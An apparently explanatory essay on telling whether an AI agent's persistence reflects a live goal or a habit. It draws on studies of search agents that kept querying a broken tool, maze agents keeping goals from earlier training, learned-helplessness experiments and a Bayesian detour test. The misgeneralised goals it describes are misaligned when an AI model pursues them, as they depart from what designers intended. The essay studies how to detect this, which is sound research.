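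The agents called the failed source's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most rarely stopped searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. This often kept them from answering correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions when left to decide for itself, but it was right on 114 of them when the researchers made it answer at that point.

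An agent might keep searching because it expects a later search to succeed, so the researchers also asked copies of the agent to estimate its chance of being right if it kept searching and if it answered now. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points (about 5%) where its own estimates favored answering. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points (about 11%).

This resembles a readout that falls while behavior continues, but these estimates are only an analogue of a critic. Training fits a critic to the rewards an agent received, whereas these probabilities are answers a copy of the model gave when asked, and a different question might have produced different numbers. Qwen3-8B also overestimated the benefit of continuing to search, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered at once. The agent may not have formed any such estimate while it was choosing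 what to do. The judgments about usefulness are more reliable because they agreed with what the open models wrote in their own reasoning at 87–96% of decision points.

The agents may have kept searching out of habit or to find evidence before they answered. Another experiment in the study helps to separate these explanations by giving the agents a working backup search tool, which the prompt suggested using when the main one wasn't useful. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B typically switched after the first useless result, as one would expect if they were looking for evidence. By the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions. Its persistence with the broken tool looks more like a habit, though a small model may also have failed to use the suggestion.

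An agent can also stop for reasons unrelated to the failed source. When Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models about the limit of eight actions, they answered much more often, but mostly on the last action. With a limit of sixteen, they moved their answers to the sixteenth. The increase in answers therefore does not by itself show that useless results made the models stop. To test for that effect, the researchers compared decisions at the same step. They subtracted the chance of answering after a history with an earlier useful result from the chance after only useless results. The difference should be positive if useless results make an agent stop. In the four open models, without any help, it was between −0.11 and −0.02.

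Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, since its stopping partly followed the evidence. Most of the detailed tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current agents. But comparing behavior at equal steps would be useful for any agent. For example, a robot whose battery runs low in the afternoon will make fewer trips to bay 3 then, so the engineer should compare its afternoons with those of the control copy.

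### Early goals that persist in behavior

Behavior can reflect past training, much as a cached value can. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a colored shape, such as a blue diamond, in a maze. They trained copies of each agent on another object, such as a red cross, then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They did this for 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each.

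The choices were fairly consistent. Object scores based on three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the favorite in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second. The agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on red crosses.

Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients. Each feature has a weight, and the value v of an object is the sum of its features' weights. With objects A and B in the maze, the chance that the agent reaches A first is

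P(A) = e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

where the 1 represents reaching neither. Training on an object changes the weights of its features until the object's value reaches a target. In the simplest case, every feature is equally easy to learn and training on one doesn't affect the others. Each of the object's two features then changes by the same amount:

new weight = old weight + (target − old value of the object) / 2

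Suppose the target is 2 and all weights start at 0. Training on blue diamonds raises the weights for blue and diamond to 1. Training on red crosses then raises the weights for red and cross to 1 and leaves those for blue and diamond unchanged. A blue diamond still has a value of 2, so the agent is as likely to choose it as a red cross.

The old goal can even have the higher value if the two objects share a feature. Training on red diamonds raises the values of red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross then already has a value of 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. The final values are 2 for the red cross and 2.5 for the red diamond. If the agent were offered both, it would choose the diamond 59% of the time and the cross 36%, although its latest training was entirely on red crosses. Brown and Young observed the same general pattern in their agents, in which a repeated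 feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise.

The full model also allows for features that are easier to learn or that agents confuse with one another. Across 298 agents, it correctly predicted the favorite in 88% of pairs with a clear favorite, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of training. The evidence comes from one kind of maze and one type of network, with a single random seed for each agent.

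These results make it harder to judge a readout by behavior. In second-stage mazes that contained only red crosses, the agent would have appeared to care about nothing else. If its critic gave a high value to a blue diamond, an observer might dismiss that value as stale, even though the agent would still go to a blue diamond if offered one. Brown and Young inferred preferences from choices and didn't compare them with the critic's output, so it isn't known whether the old goal would have been detectable from that output.

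The agent also had no chance in those mazes to learn that blue diamonds no longer earned a reward. Its preference for them was a current goal by the definition used here, because it sought them out in unfamiliar mazes. But the designers, who chose red crosses as its latest goal, could reasonably call that preference out of date.

### Choosing a test that separates the explanations

Observing the same behavior many times can't distinguish between explanations that all predict it. Schulz and Scheuber give an example from research on learned helplessness, in which animals that have received inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks they could end. The animals might have learned that nothing they do matters, or passivity might be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress when they can end the shocks. For decades, experiments with shocks couldn't separate these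 accounts because both predicted the same behavior.

Amat and coworkers ran a test for which the accounts made different predictions. They let rats end their shocks by turning a wheel, but silenced the brain region thought to suppress passivity when an animal has control. The rats still learned to end the shocks. A day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Only the account in which passivity is the default predicted this.

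The engineer can apply the same reasoning to the robot with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of an explanation according to how well it predicts an observation. Suppose the robot keeps driving to bay 3 after the devaluation, and she thinks it equally likely that reaching the bay is still a goal and that the trips are a habit. She estimates a 0.95 probability that the robot would persist if the bay is still a goal, and 0.9 if the trips are a habit. She then closes the usual corridor. She expects the robot to take an unfamiliar route to the bay with a probability of 0.8 if the bay is still a goal, but only 0.1 if the trips are a habit. These numbers are invented.

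| Observation | Probability if the goal is live | Probability if it is a habit | Resulting probability of a live goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot persists | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| It persists and takes the new route | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 | 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.89 |
| It persists but doesn't take the new route | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.19 |

With equal starting probabilities, the last column is the probability of the observed behavior if the goal is live, divided by the sum of both probabilities. For the robot that takes the new route, this is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.09), or about 0.89. Persistence alone barely moves the estimate from 0.5, and even ten days of it would raise the estimate only to 0.63. The engineer would have to watch for about 39 days to learn as much as she would from one successful detour. In practice it would take longer, because this calculation treats each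 day as independent evidence, but a robot with a habit on Monday will probably still have it on Tuesday.

The result depends heavily on how good the robot is at finding new routes. If it would manage the detour only 30% of the time with a live goal, a failure would lower the probability to 0.45 instead of 0.19. The engineer can estimate this success rate from the robot's detours to its charger. To estimate the habit figure, she could train copies to repeat a fixed route, close that route, and see how often they reach the bay by accident.

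She can include the readout in the same calculation. If a stale critic would give bay 3 a value of 10 whether or not the goal is live, seeing the 10 doesn't change the probabilities. If she knows the robot's planner uses the critic to score the ends of its plans, a high value is more likely when the goal is live, so she should count it as evidence for a live goal.

Langosco and colleagues did a calculation of this kind in a small grid. They computed the probability of each path if the agent was heading for a particular square, then averaged over all the squares that might be its goal. They compared this average with the path's probability under a policy that had no goal. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorized a single route and moved randomly everywhere else. The method needs a list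 of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues warn that the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

A successful detour still leaves some doubt about which outcome the robot wants. If its charger is next to bay 3, it may have taken the new corridor to reach the charger. To find out, the engineer would have to move the charger and close the corridor again. Langosco and colleagues similarly had to let their agent through the wall to learn that it wasn't trying to reach the wall.
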